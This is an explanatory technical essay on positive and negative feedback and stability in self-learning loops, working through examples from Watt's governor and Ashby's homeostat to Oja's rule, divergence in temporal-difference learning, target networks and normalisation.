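# Stability and positive versus negative feedback in self-learning control loops

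## Feedback sign, loop gain and the self-learning loop

A self-learning system changes its own parameters, memory or rules in response to the results of its earlier behaviour. A neural network in training adjusts its weights after each batch of errors, an adaptive autopilot retunes its control gains in flight, and a software agent may write notes that it reads on its next task. These systems are all feedback loops, because the results of one round shape the next. Engineers have studied such loops since the age of steam. Their theory describes what happens to a disturbance after it travels around the loop. It may die away, persist as an oscillation, or grow until it reaches some limit.

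A loop's stability depends on whether the change it feeds back opposes the disturbance or adds to it, how large that change is, and how late it arrives. Basic arithmetic with the sign and size is enough to explain why a loop can fail by correcting too hard as well as by reinforcing its own errors.

### Equilibrium, sign and gain

The *state* of a loop consists of the quantities that carry over from one cycle to the next, such as the temperature of a heated room or the weights of a network. An *equilibrium* is a state that the loop leaves unchanged, and it is *stable* if small deviations from it die out. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby tests for stability by displacing a system from its equilibrium and seeing whether it returns under its own laws. A cube resting on one face returns after a tilt of 5 degrees. A cone balanced on its point does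 not, and a billiard ball stays where the push left it. A pencil standing on its flat end may survive a tilt of 1 degree but fall at 5, so a claim that a system is stable is incomplete unless it specifies the disturbances. A stable state can also be undesirable. Ashby's example is burning petrol, which returns to the burning state after being half put out.

*Negative feedback* opposes the deviation that caused it. In Watt's governor for the steam engine, two balls swing on rods around a rotating shaft. When the engine speeds up, the balls rise and a linkage closes the intake valves. When the engine slows, the balls fall and the valves open. In *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener classed this feedback as negative because it opposes what the engine is already doing.

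*Positive feedback* adds to the deviation that caused it. In one of Ashby's exercises, buses start out evenly spaced. If one is delayed, it has more passengers to pick up at each stop, which takes longer and puts it further behind. The bus after it has fewer to pick up and closes the gap. "Positive" does not imply approval here. In everyday speech, praise and reward are positive feedback, but a reward for reducing an error normally belongs to a negative loop, because it strengthens whatever shrinks the deviation.

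The *loop gain*, L, is the signed change that comes back after one trip round the loop, per unit of change put in. If raising the state by 1 unit brings back a change of −0.5, then L = −0.5.

### Accumulating loops

In an *accumulating loop*, each cycle's change adds to the existing state. In a 1948 article that shares its title with the book, Wiener described picking up a pencil in this way: the arm moves so that the amount by which the pencil is not yet picked up decreases at each stage. Training a network in small steps has the same form, because each step adds a correction to the weights already there. Let x be the deviation from equilibrium and let t count the cycles. Then

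x(t+1) = x(t) + L x(t) = (1 + L) x(t).

Each cycle multiplies a small deviation by 1 + L, called the *multiplier*. After n cycles the deviation is (1 + L)ⁿ times its starting value. Starting from x = 10, each of five values of L gives a different outcome.

| L | Multiplier 1 + L | x over the first cycles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.63 | settles smoothly |
| −1.5 | −0.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25, 0.63 | settles while alternating |
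| −2 | −1 | 10, −10, 10, −10, 10 | oscillates for ever |
| −2.5 | −1.5 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.8, 50.6 | oscillates with growing size |
| +0.1 | 1.1 | 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3, 14.6 | runs away |

The deviation dies out only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, so L must lie between −2 and 0. At L = −1, a single cycle removes the deviation. Four of the five rows have negative feedback, but only two of those four settle, so negative feedback does not guarantee stability. Wiener illustrated this with a badly designed thermostat, which can make the temperature of a house swing violently. He compared it to a patient with an injured cerebellum who reaches for a cigarette and swings his hand past it, then past it again on the way back.

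The last row (L = +0.1) looks the mildest over a few cycles, but its deviation reaches about 1,174 after 50. The obvious remedy, making every change smaller, cures overcorrection but only delays a runaway. Halving the strength of the L = −2.5 loop gives L = −1.25 and a multiplier of −0.25, so the oscillation vanishes within a few cycles. Halving +0.1 gives +0.05, and the deviation still grows without end, doubling about every 14 cycles instead of every 7. To stop the growth, a designer has to reverse the sign of the total gain, for instance by adding a second influence with a gain of −0.3, which brings the total to −0.2.

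The oscillation at L = −2 is a borderline case whose size depends on where it starts, so a start at 4 would give swings of 4. A *limit cycle* is an oscillation that sustains itself at a size set by the loop rather than by the starting point. It usually appears when the correction is too strong near equilibrium and weakens further out. Suppose L depends on the deviation x as L = −2.5 + 0.005x². From x = 2 the state then runs 2, −2.96, 4.31, −6.07, 7.98, −9.43, 9.95, −10.0, and goes on swinging between 10 and −10, where L is exactly −2. From x = 12 it settles into the same swing. Bounded oscillation therefore does not show that the equilibrium is stable. In this example the equilibrium repels every small deviation, and the swings stay bounded only because the correction weakens as they grow.

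### Replacing loops

In a *replacing loop*, each cycle's result takes the place of the old state. A company that discards its model every month and trains a new one from scratch, on data that the old model helped to produce, runs a loop of this kind. The old weights are gone, and they matter only through the traces they left in the data. With a constant outside input u, the recurrence is

x(t+1) = L x(t) + u.

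At equilibrium, x(t+1) = x(t), which gives x = u/(1 − L). Subtracting this value from both sides shows that each cycle multiplies the remaining deviation by L. The next table starts from x = 0 with u = 10.

| L | x over the first cycles | u/(1 − L) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | 6.67 | settles while alternating |
| +0.1 | 0, 10, 11, 11.1, 11.11 | 11.11 | settles smoothly |
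| +0.9 | 0, 10, 19, 27.1, 34.4 | 100 | settles slowly |
| −1.5 | 0, 10, −5, 17.5, −16.3 | 4 | oscillates with growing size |
| +1 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | none | grows steadily |
| +1.1 | 0, 10, 21, 33.1, 46.4 | −100 | runs away |

The replacing loop settles at u/(1 − L) when L lies between −1 and 1. Loops like this are the source of a common rule of thumb that positive feedback is harmless below a gain of one. With L = +0.1, the replacing loop settles at 11.11, but the accumulating loop runs away. An accumulating loop carries its whole old state into each cycle, so its multiplier is already one before the feedback arrives, and any positive feedback raises the multiplier above one. Whether the rule applies to a learner therefore depends on whether its updates replace the old state or add to it.

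Engineers call an accumulating loop "integrating" because it sums its inputs over time. They call a replacing loop "memoryless" because it retains nothing of its old state except what is fed back.

Even replacing loops are not entirely harmless. With L just below 1, the loop is stable, but its resting point is very sensitive to the gain. At L = 0.9 the loop magnifies its outside input tenfold, and raising L to 0.95 doubles the resting value from 100 to 200.

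### From amplifiers to cybernetics

Telephone engineers knew the expression u/(1 − L) long before anyone applied it to learning. Long-distance lines needed many amplifiers in series, and the effects of small changes in battery voltage added up along the chain. *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (Black, 1934) proposed building an amplifier with much more gain than needed, for example 40 decibels more (a factor of 100 in voltage), and feeding the output back to the input to remove the excess. Black wrote μ for the factor by which the amplifier multiplies a voltage and β for the factor applied by the return path, so a voltage is multiplied by μβ in one trip around the loop. Feedback divides the output, and the amplifier's own noise and distortion, by 1 − μβ. When the supply rose from 240 to 260 volts, the gain of such an amplifier varied by less than 0.01 decibel, compared with about 0.7 decibel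 for a conventional design. A field trial at Morristown, New Jersey, ran seventy of these amplifiers in series.

Black called feedback positive if it raised the amplifier's gain and negative if it lowered it. His usage usually agrees with a definition by sign, but not always. If μβ = 3, the returned voltage reinforces the original, so the feedback is positive by sign. But it multiplies the gain by 1/(1 − 3) = −0.5, which is smaller than one in size, so the feedback is negative by Black's rule. The formula gives an equilibrium but does not show that the circuit reaches it. The loop in the last row of the table above also has an equilibrium, at −100, but runs away from it.

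Black knew that his diagrams left this question open. He had suspected that an amplifier would "sing", or oscillate on its own, whenever μβ reached one with no phase shift, but experiments indicated that something more was involved. He took the problem to Harry Nyquist, another engineer in the Bell telephone system, who found a general criterion for stability. An amplifier is stable if the curve of μβ, plotted for every frequency, does not enclose the point 1. Frequency matters because of phase lag, the delay that can turn an opposing signal into a reinforcing one. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, engineers can also measure the curve by opening the loop and feeding in a signal of varying frequency, even when they do not know the equations of every part.

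One of Black's results seems to contradict the second table. He had evidence that μβ could be as large as 10,000 in size without singing, provided that its phase was right, whereas the replacing loop in the table already diverges at L = −1.5. The explanation is that a voltage takes time to move. Suppose that each short cycle replaces only a fraction a of the state:

x(t+1) = (1 − a) x(t) + a (L x(t) + u).

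The multiplier is now 1 − a(1 − L). With L = −100 and a = 0.01 it equals −0.01, and the loop settles almost immediately, although full replacement would multiply every deviation by −100. With L = +1.1 the multiplier is 1 + 0.1a, which exceeds one for any positive a. Gradual updating can therefore stabilize a loop with strong negative feedback, but not one whose loop gain exceeds one.

Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* traces the development from Nyquist's work in 1932 to a general theory of servomechanisms, published by 1945. Servomechanisms are machines that use feedback to correct their own position or speed. Wiener and others then applied the same ideas to nerves and muscles. Ashby asked how a system could find the right feedback for itself, a question that bears more directly on learning.

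### Many variables, many multipliers

A real learner's state consists of many variables, and changing one changes others. This makes it risky to judge stability by tracing a disturbance around the loop by eye, as Ashby showed in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* with a system of two variables. On each cycle, the new x is half the old y, and the new y is half the old x. The feedback is positive because an increase in either variable raises the other. The equilibrium at zero is still stable, because a disturbance that travels from x to y and back returns at a quarter of its size. Starting from (10, 10), the system goes to (5, 5), then to (2.5, 2.5), and on towards zero.

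The general method is to find directions in which the loop only rescales a deviation, keeping the variables in the same proportion. The multiplier for such a direction is called an *eigenvalue*. Ashby's system has two. A deviation in which x and y are equal is multiplied by ½ on each cycle, and one in which they are opposite is multiplied by −½, so it shrinks and changes sign. The equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue is smaller than one in absolute value. The same condition applies in loops where the deviation also rotates and the eigenvalues are complex numbers.

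One bad direction is enough for divergence, and it can stay hidden for a long time. Take a learner with two weights whose deviations from equilibrium follow

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.3y(t),
y(t+1) = 0.3x(t) + 0.8y(t).

When one weight is held at equilibrium, the other's deviation is multiplied by 0.8 each cycle. When both adapt together, opposite deviations are multiplied by 0.5 each cycle and equal deviations by 1.1. If the deviations start at (10, −9.9), the equal part is only 0.05. By cycle 10 they have fallen to about (0.14, 0.12), and the total error appears to converge rapidly. But the equal part keeps growing, and both deviations reach about 5.9 by cycle 50 and 689 by cycle 100. Neither a short test run nor a separate check on each weight would have revealed the instability.

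Eigenvalues describe a system's long-run behaviour but not its first few cycles, when one variable can push another far from equilibrium before both decline. If the system is nonlinear, as nearly all learners are, they describe its behaviour only near the equilibrium.

### The inner loop and the learning loop

The gain was fixed in nearly all of these examples. A self-learning system usually contains a fast *inner loop* that acts on the world and a slower *learning loop* that adjusts how the inner loop acts. Ashby's earlier book, *Design for a Brain* (1952), illustrates the difference with an autopilot that keeps an aircraft level. If the aircraft rolls to the right, the autopilot moves the ailerons to roll it left. If a mechanic connects the ailerons in reverse, the feedback becomes positive, and an ordinary autopilot will keep increasing the roll. A second loop that detected the growing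 roll and changed the connection could save the aircraft.

Ashby built a machine with such a second loop and called it the homeostat. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet, and each unit sent the others a current in proportion to its magnet's displacement. According to the equation of motion in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, each needle's acceleration depends on a weighted sum of all the outputs, less a drag term. The weights, which may be positive or negative, are the gains of the inner loop. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and a stepping switch moved to a new position, replacing some of the weights with values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch kept stepping until the magnet returned. The four switches had 25 positions each, giving 390,625 combinations.

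In one demonstration, Ashby ran a single unit and reversed a connection by hand. The magnet became unstable, the switch stepped once, and the new setting happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked. Di Paolo's (2006) lecture notes on the homeostat describe the arrangement as double feedback, with one loop running through the environment and the other running from the "essential variables", which must stay within bounds, to the parameters that govern behaviour.

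According to the British Library, Ashby regarded this return to equilibrium as equivalent to the brain's capacity for learning, and Wiener called the idea "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day". The homeostat proves that a mechanism can correct the sign of its own feedback without being told which connection is wrong, but it searches at random. If each of n connections had an even chance of being right on each try and all had to be right together, four connections would take 16 tries on average and a hundred would take about 10³⁰. Present-day learners avoid this long search by using the error to choose the direction of each change, so the sign and size of the learning loop's own response matter a great deal.

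In another experiment, Ashby joined two of the machine's magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The system became unstable, searched, and found new weights that held it steady. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again. These weights worked only with the fibre attached, so a learned equilibrium depends on the conditions under which it was learned.

Once a learner can alter its own gain, L is no longer a constant that an analyst can measure once. It becomes part of the state. Consider an accumulating loop with a correction gain g (so that L = −g) and a constant disturbance of 1 on every cycle:

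x(t+1) = x(t) − g x(t) + 1.

For g between 0 and 2, the loop settles at an error of 1/g. If a learning rule raises g a little whenever the error is larger than 0.4, the resting error falls from 2 at g = 0.5 to 1 at g = 1 and 0.67 at g = 1.5. These results suggest that raising g further will keep reducing the error. However, an error of 0.4 would require g = 2.5, and above g = 2 the multiplier 1 − g falls below −1, so the error oscillates with growing size. The rule responds to these larger errors by raising g further.

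The inner loop's feedback is always negative, but the learning loop's feedback changes from negative to positive as g rises past 2. Below g = 2, a higher gain reduces the error and so reduces the pressure to raise the gain further, whereas above g = 2 it increases both. A stability test at g = 1 would have given the right result for that gain, but it would not have predicted the loop's later behavior.

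If the learning loop is much slower than the inner loop, an analyst can hold g fixed, compute the multiplier for every value that g might reach, and check that every multiplier lies between −1 and 1. That calculation can mislead when the two loops run at similar speeds. The analyst then has to treat x and g together, often with a Lyapunov function, a measure of deviation that falls along every path. Here a cap of 1.5 on g would keep the loop stable, but the error would settle at 0.67 and never meet the target. The cap works only if the learning rule cannot change it.

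## Drawing the loop and finding its sign

In the examples so far, the loop gain L was given. For a real learner, an analyst has to derive it from the update rule. The analyst finds its sign first, because a smaller step size cannot fix positive feedback in an accumulating loop. The derivation takes five steps.

1. List every quantity in the loop's state.
2. Choose an equilibrium to test, and hold all outside inputs constant.
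3. Cut the loop at one point, usually where the state enters a new cycle.
4. Raise the quantity at the cut by a small amount and work out, link by link, how everything downstream responds.
5. Check whether the change that arrives at the far side of the cut has the same sign as the original push (positive feedback) or the opposite sign (negative feedback). In an accumulating loop, the returning change is the update alone, without the old state.

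If there is only one path round the loop, counting is enough. An odd number of links that turn a rise into a fall makes the feedback negative, and an even number makes it positive. Ashby's autopilot has one such link, from roll to aileron. Connecting the ailerons in reverse adds a second, and the two cancel. The position of the cut makes no difference, because the same links multiply together in any order. Counting fails when paths branch and rejoin. The analyst then needs the size of the change along each path, and has to add them up. (Some controllers must work without knowing the sign of one of their links, a problem that adaptive control treats separately.)

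Step 1 is easy to get wrong because a learner's state may include running averages, a store of past experience or a second copy of its network. If the list omits one of these, the analysis treats it as fixed and leaves any feedback that runs through it out of the sum.

### Hebbian growth and Oja's correction

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949) that a connection between two nerve cells strengthens when one of them repeatedly helps to fire the other. In the simplest mathematical version, a cell receives an input x through a connection of weight w and produces the output y = wx. After each input, the weight changes by

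Δw = ηxy,

where η is the learning rate, a small positive number that scales every change. Raising w makes y larger in the direction of x, which makes the product xy larger, which raises w again. No link inverts the push. If every input is either 1 or −1, then x² = 1 and the change is simply ηw, so L = +η. With η = 0.1, a weight that starts at 0.1 reaches 11.7 after 50 cycles.

In 1982 the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja added a term that shrinks the weight when the output is large:

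Δw = η(xy − y²w).

For inputs of 1 or −1, the update becomes η(w − w³). The rule now has two return paths of opposite sign, and which one is stronger depends on w. A small change in w changes the update by η(1 − 3w²) per unit, so L is +η at the equilibrium w = 0 and −2η at the equilibria w = 1 and w = −1. The feedback is therefore positive at 0 and negative at 1 and −1.

With η = 0.1, a weight that starts at 0.1 climbs to 0.25 after 10 cycles, 0.57 after 20 and 0.89 after 30 before levelling off at 1. A weight that starts at 2 falls to 1.4 and then to 1.27. The sign of L changes at w ≈ 0.58. Below that value, two nearby weights move apart even though both climb towards 1.

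The positive feedback near zero is useful because without it, a weight that started close to zero would stay there and learn nothing. A weight that starts at −0.1 ends at −1, so the small initial difference decides the outcome. Oja showed that with many inputs, the weights settle at a total length of one, along the direction in which the inputs vary most. His correction limits the size of the weights but still allows them to match the pattern in the inputs.

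Oja's term restrains growth as it happens, but the best-known restraint in the brain is much slower. Turrigiano and colleagues reported in 1998 that cultured neurons from rat cortex strengthened their synapses when a drug silenced them for two days, and weakened them after two days of excess activity. Neuroscientists call this *synaptic scaling*. It is one of several forms of *homeostatic plasticity*, the negative feedback that returns a cell's activity towards a set level. Synaptic scaling takes hours to days, whereas Hebbian changes can appear within seconds or minutes. Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli pointed out in *The Temporal Paradox of Hebbian Learning and Homeostatic Plasticity* (2017) that simulated networks stay stable only if some restraint acts within seconds to minutes. They concluded that the brain probably has faster compensating processes alongside the slow ones.

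A small change to Oja's rule shows why the speed of the restraint matters. If y² is replaced by a running average h, which moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the current y² on each cycle, the rule becomes Δw = η(1 − h)w. The equilibrium at w = 1 and the sign of the restraint do not change. Starting again from w = 0.1 with η = 0.1, the weight peaks at about 1.3 if the average covers a tenth of the gap per cycle. If it covers a thousandth, the weight passes 10 before it starts to fall. For a cell with a limited firing range, an overshoot of that size may be as harmful as a true runaway.

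### Estimates trained on other estimates

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor, here 0.99, once for every step it lies in the future. *Temporal-difference learning* moves a state's value estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Training estimates on other estimates is called *bootstrapping*.

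*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives an example with two states and one weight, θ. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so the correct value of both states is zero. The learner estimates the values as θ and 2θ, so θ = 0 is exactly right.

The state of the loop is θ, and the equilibrium to test is θ = 0. Suppose θ rises by 1. In an update from state 1, the estimate rises by 1 and the target rises by 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. The error (target minus estimate) therefore rises by 0.98, and the update pushes θ further up. In an update from state 2, the estimate rises by 2 and the target by 1.98, so the error falls by 0.02. The update rule doubles this change to −0.04 because θ is multiplied by 2 in the value of state 2. The table gives the two return paths without the factor η.

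| Update from | Through the estimate | Through the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | −1 | +1.98 | +0.98 |
| State 2 | −4 | +3.96 | −0.04 |

An analyst who forgot that the target depends on θ would see only the column for the estimate, and would conclude that the feedback is negative everywhere. If a share p of the updates comes from state 1, the average loop gain is

L = η[0.98p − 0.04(1 − p)] = η(1.02p − 0.04).

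The loop gain changes from negative to positive at p ≈ 0.04, because it takes about 25 updates from state 2 to outweigh one from state 1. An agent that follows the transitions spends nearly all its time in state 2, so p is close to zero and the loop is stable. If the learner instead draws both states equally often, then p = 0.5, and with η = 0.1 the loop gain is +0.047 and the error doubles about every 15 updates. With the same η and p = 0, the error takes about 173 updates to halve.

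The failure requires bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data together, a combination that the reinforcement-learning researchers Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the *deadly triad*. *Function approximation* means that one formula with shared weights produces the values of many states, so a change made for one state alters the others. *Off-policy data* are training data that do not follow the state frequencies of the behaviour under evaluation. Removing any one of the three makes the two-state example settle. Without bootstrapping, training uses the rewards that actually follow, which are all zero. This removes the path through the target and leaves L = −η(4 − 3p), which is negative for every p. With a separate table entry for each state, the estimate for state 2 shrinks on its own, and the estimate for state 1 follows it. With on-policy data, p stays below the threshold.

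### From counterexamples to experiments

Leemon Baird published the best-known case of this divergence in 1995. His "star" problem has six states. Five of them lead to the sixth, which leads to itself, and all rewards are zero. The learner estimates the value of each outer state as w₀ + 2wᵢ, where wᵢ is that state's weight, and the value of the sixth, central state as 2w₀ + w₆. With seven weights for six states, it can represent any set of values, so the divergence is not caused by a lack of capacity. The learner updates every state equally often. If all the weights start positive and the central estimate is well above the others, each of the five outer updates raises the shared weight w₀ and only the sixth lowers it, so the estimates grow without limit.

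In 1997 John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved that temporal-difference learning converges if the value estimate is linear in its weights and the updates follow the frequencies with which the agent's own behaviour visits each state. In such on-policy data, the next states have the same long-run frequencies as the current ones, so adjusting the weights changes the values of both by the same amount in mean square. The discount then makes the return path through the target weaker than the one through the current estimate, so learning converges. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, write this condition on the two paths as an inequality that can fail off-policy, where the next-state term may be arbitrarily large. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a nonlinear estimator that diverges even on-policy, so their guarantee does not extend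 to neural networks.

Yet neural networks often worked. The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play many Atari games from screen images, combines all three ingredients. It uses Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates the value of each action and assumes the agent will next take the action with the highest estimate. It also trains on stored experience from its earlier behaviour, which makes the data even more off-policy.

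*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) examines how often such systems diverge. The researchers trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each, for about 20 million frames per run. They varied the kind of target, the size of the network and the number of real rewards the learner collects before bootstrapping. They also varied how strongly the learner favoured surprising experiences when sampling training data, which makes the data more off-policy. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They called any estimate beyond that limit *soft divergence*.

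No run grew without bound, but soft divergence was common. Ordinary Q-learning exceeded the limit in 61% of its runs. Each ingredient of the triad had a measurable effect. Soft divergence occurred in 94% of the Q-learning runs that used one real reward before bootstrapping, compared with 21% of those that used ten. A stronger preference for surprising experiences raised the rate from 52% to 77%. The rate also rose from 53% for small networks to 67% for larger ones, although the researchers had expected larger networks to behave more like a table of separate entries and diverge less.

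Estimates frequently rose above a million and then fell back below 100. The team reproduced this pattern in the two-state example by giving the learner a second weight, u, so that the estimates became w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The values first appeared to diverge and then converged to zero, because as u grows, the ratio between the two estimates approaches one and the target no longer exceeds the estimate. As with Oja's rule, positive feedback at the starting point did not determine the system's final state.

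Runs with unrealistic estimates tended to play worse, even though the estimates later recovered. Some runs with estimates near 1,000 still played reasonably well, apparently because the actions stayed in roughly the right order. No run showed unbounded growth, but the runs were short by the standards of the field, and it could still occur elsewhere.

### Target networks

DQN already used a *target network* to steady the target. This second copy of the learner's network supplies the next-state values and stays frozen while the main network trains. After a set number of updates, the learner copies the main network into it. In the loop diagram, freezing the target network blocks the path through the target and leaves only the path through the estimate, which is negative. The path through the target reopens each time the learner copies the main network.

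In the two-state example, let θ̄ be the frozen weight. Between copies, θ moves towards Kθ̄, where

K = 1.98(2 − p)/(4 − 3p).

If the learner waits long enough, each copy therefore replaces θ̄ with Kθ̄. The target network turns an accumulating loop into a replacing loop with gain K, which settles if K is below one. At p = 0.5, K is 1.188, so the loop diverges. Waiting longer between copies slows the divergence but does not stop it, as the following figures for η = 0.1 show.

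| Updates between copies | Multiplier per copy | Updates for the error to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.047 | about 15 |
| 10 | 1.177 | about 42 |
| 100 | 1.188 | about 400 |
| 1,000 | 1.188 | about 4,000 |

K falls below one at exactly the value of p where L changed sign, so the target network does not enlarge the safe range here. Van Hasselt and colleagues noted the same slow divergence in their version of the example. Kang proves a general form of this result. If the main network fits the frozen target completely before each copy, the procedure is identical to *fitted value iteration*, an older method that solves a new regression problem each round. The combined system then converges only where fitted value iteration does.

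In the Atari experiments, however, target networks clearly helped. Double Q-learning, which uses one copy of the network to choose the next action and another to value it, diverged softly in about 10% of runs. A variant that kept this correction for overestimated values, but took the values from the network being trained, diverged softly in 33%.

Part of the explanation is that a real learner has many weights, and then complete fitting can be stable where immediate updating is not. Suppose two weights have deviations x and y. With the target frozen at (x̄, ȳ), they would settle at 1.5(x̄ + ȳ) and −1.5(x̄ + ȳ), and each update moves x a tenth of the remaining distance and y a hundredth. If the target follows every update, the deviations oscillate and grow by about 1.3% per update, because y responds too slowly to cancel the growth in x. Complete fitting gives y time to catch up. After the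 first copy to the target, the deviations are equal and opposite, so their sum is zero, and the second copy removes them. In this example, the deviations still diverge if the target is copied every 10 updates, but converge if it is copied every 50.

Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, gives the most exact account of when the device suffices, for Q-learning with estimates that are linear in the weights. The best next action can change from one update to the next, which switches the gains, so the eigenvalues of a single matrix are not enough to determine stability. Lee uses the *joint spectral radius*, the fastest long-run growth per step that any sequence of switches can produce. If this radius is below one when the weights are fitted completely to each frozen target, and the learning rate is small enough for the weights to settle between copies, then the learner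 converges to the exact solution of its equations for every sufficiently long copying period. If the radius is above one, sufficiently long periods fail the test, even where copying after every update would pass.

The theorem does not settle intermediate periods, which can fail when both extremes pass or pass when both fail. It also does not define how long a period must be to count as long enough. A radius above one does not prove divergence, because the learner may never go through the damaging sequence of switches. Lee obtains similar results for soft updates, in which the target moves a fraction of the way towards the main network after every step. That fraction has to be small but not zero, since a target that never moves cannot reach the solution.

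Recent texts disagree about how stable learning is with neural networks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DQN as convergent because of such design features, and cites sufficient conditions from 2008 and 2023. Kang objects that the regression may have several local minima with a neural network, and that convergence requires assumptions nobody can check in practice. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the middle position that target networks and stored experience made DQN stable enough to use but did not remove the underlying instability. The Atari results fit Bista's description best, since even double Q-learning went from 2% soft divergence to 23% as the data became more off-policy.

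### Regularisation and normalisation

Another remedy is *regularisation*, which adds a second influence with negative gain by pulling every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. In the two-state example, a pull of strength r changes the loop gain to η(1.02p − 0.04 − r), so at p = 0.5 any r above 0.47 makes the feedback negative.

Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, combined such a pull with a slowly moving target network and limits on the size of the weights. They proved convergence for several linear algorithms that can otherwise diverge, including Q-learning. The proof requires that the numbers describing each state are not too large, which can be achieved by rescaling them. However, the learner converges to a regularised solution, which can differ from the one the designer wanted.

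The difference did not show in the two-state example because the correct weight there was zero. Suppose instead that state 1 gives a reward of −0.98 and state 2 a reward of 0.02. The correct values are now 1 and 2, so θ should be 1. At p = 0.5, with a pull of strength 0.5, the average update is

Δθ = η(0.47θ − 0.47 − 0.5θ) = −η(0.03θ + 0.47).

This loop is stable and settles at θ ≈ −15.7. A pull of strength 1 moves the resting point to −0.89, and stronger pulls move it closer to zero, but none brings it near 1. The regularisation has both reversed the sign of the feedback and moved the equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues give an upper limit on the error of their solution, and point out that the unregularised solution has no such limit when the data are off-policy and the formula cannot represent the true values exactly. In this example the formula can represent them exactly, and regularisation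 only does damage. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns more generally that reinforcement-learning algorithms can converge to poor behaviour without any diagnostic sign.

*Normalisation* weakens the harmful path directly. The trouble in the two-state example arose because state 2's feature was twice the size of state 1's, so the target moved almost twice as far as the estimate. If both features had size 1, either update would return −0.01 per unit, and the feedback would be negative for every p. But the learner could then no longer give the two states different values, because it has only one feature. A network with many units avoids this problem, because two sets of activities can have the same overall size and still differ in pattern.

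*Layer normalisation* rescales the activities within a layer in this way for each input separately. Gallici and colleagues analysed its effect with a version of the sign test for many weights, which checks whether the average update after a small change to the weights has a component pointing back. If it does for changes in every direction and at every setting of the weights, and the learning rate shrinks suitably over time, the learner converges.

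Suppose a push changes the current state's value by b and the next state's value by a. When the estimate is linear in its weights, the returned effect is proportional to γab − b², where γ is the discount factor. The first term is the path through the target, and the second is the path through the estimate. For any b, this expression is at most γ²a²/4. Without normalisation, a is limited only by the size of the next state's features, but layer normalisation bounds it. For γ = 0.99 and a of at most 1, the worst case is about 0.245, and a slightly stronger pull on the final layer's weights cancels it. In a network, curvature adds another term, which shrinks as the layers become wider. Gallici and colleagues conclude that layer normalisation plus regularisation guarantees convergence in a sufficiently wide network, without a target network or stored experience.

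They tested the combination of layer normalisation and regularisation on Baird's problem, where it was stable. Layer normalisation produced most of the stabilising effect, and regularisation alone made little difference. In all their other environments, layer normalisation was enough by itself. Their theorem doesn't cover that result, because it also requires regularisation. Their algorithm, PQN, equalled or exceeded human scores in 40 of 57 Atari games.

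*Batch normalisation* instead rescales each unit by its average and spread over a batch of inputs. The estimate for one state then depends on the other states in the batch, or on stored averages from earlier batches. The analyst has to add these stored averages to the list of state variables. Gallici and colleagues found that applying batch normalisation throughout PQN could make performance worse.

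Later work traces many of these failures to the choice of statistics. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) studies methods that train a separate network to choose actions. It reports that the value network learned stably with one setting but gave badly biased estimates with another, and suggests that statistics from small batches fluctuate too much. The stable setting still did poorly on one task when the store of past experience was small.

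*On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtained good results with current-batch statistics in C51, a relative of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of future reward. Computing the targets with these statistics instead of stored averages reversed the loss of performance, and training remained stable with up to 12 updates per unit of new data. Batch normalisation also worked in PQN, again without a target network or stored experience, after changes to how the algorithm computes its actions and targets. Its final aggregate score across 26 Atari games was higher than layer normalisation's. These are experimental results for particular algorithms, and batch normalisation still lacks a convergence theorem like the one for layer normalisation.

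## Measuring the gain of a learning step

A neural network has millions of weights, and its loop gain changes as it trains. For gradient descent, the basic training method, the gain in any one direction is the learning rate times the curvature of the loss in that direction.

The *loss* measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. Each step moves every weight downhill by η times the slope of the loss. Near a minimum, the loss for a single weight is roughly ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the *curvature*, the rate at which the slope steepens. The slope is λx, so

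x(t+1) = x(t) − ηλ x(t), which gives L = −ηλ.

With η = 0.1 and a start at x = 10, four curvatures give the following results.

| Curvature λ | L | Multiplier | Size of x after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00001 |
| 15 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.00001 |
| 20 | −2 | −1 | 10 |
| 25 | −2.5 | −1.5 | about 33,000 |

The stability limit of L = −2 therefore sets a maximum curvature of λ = 2/η, which is 20 here. Whether a learning rate is safe depends on the curvature.

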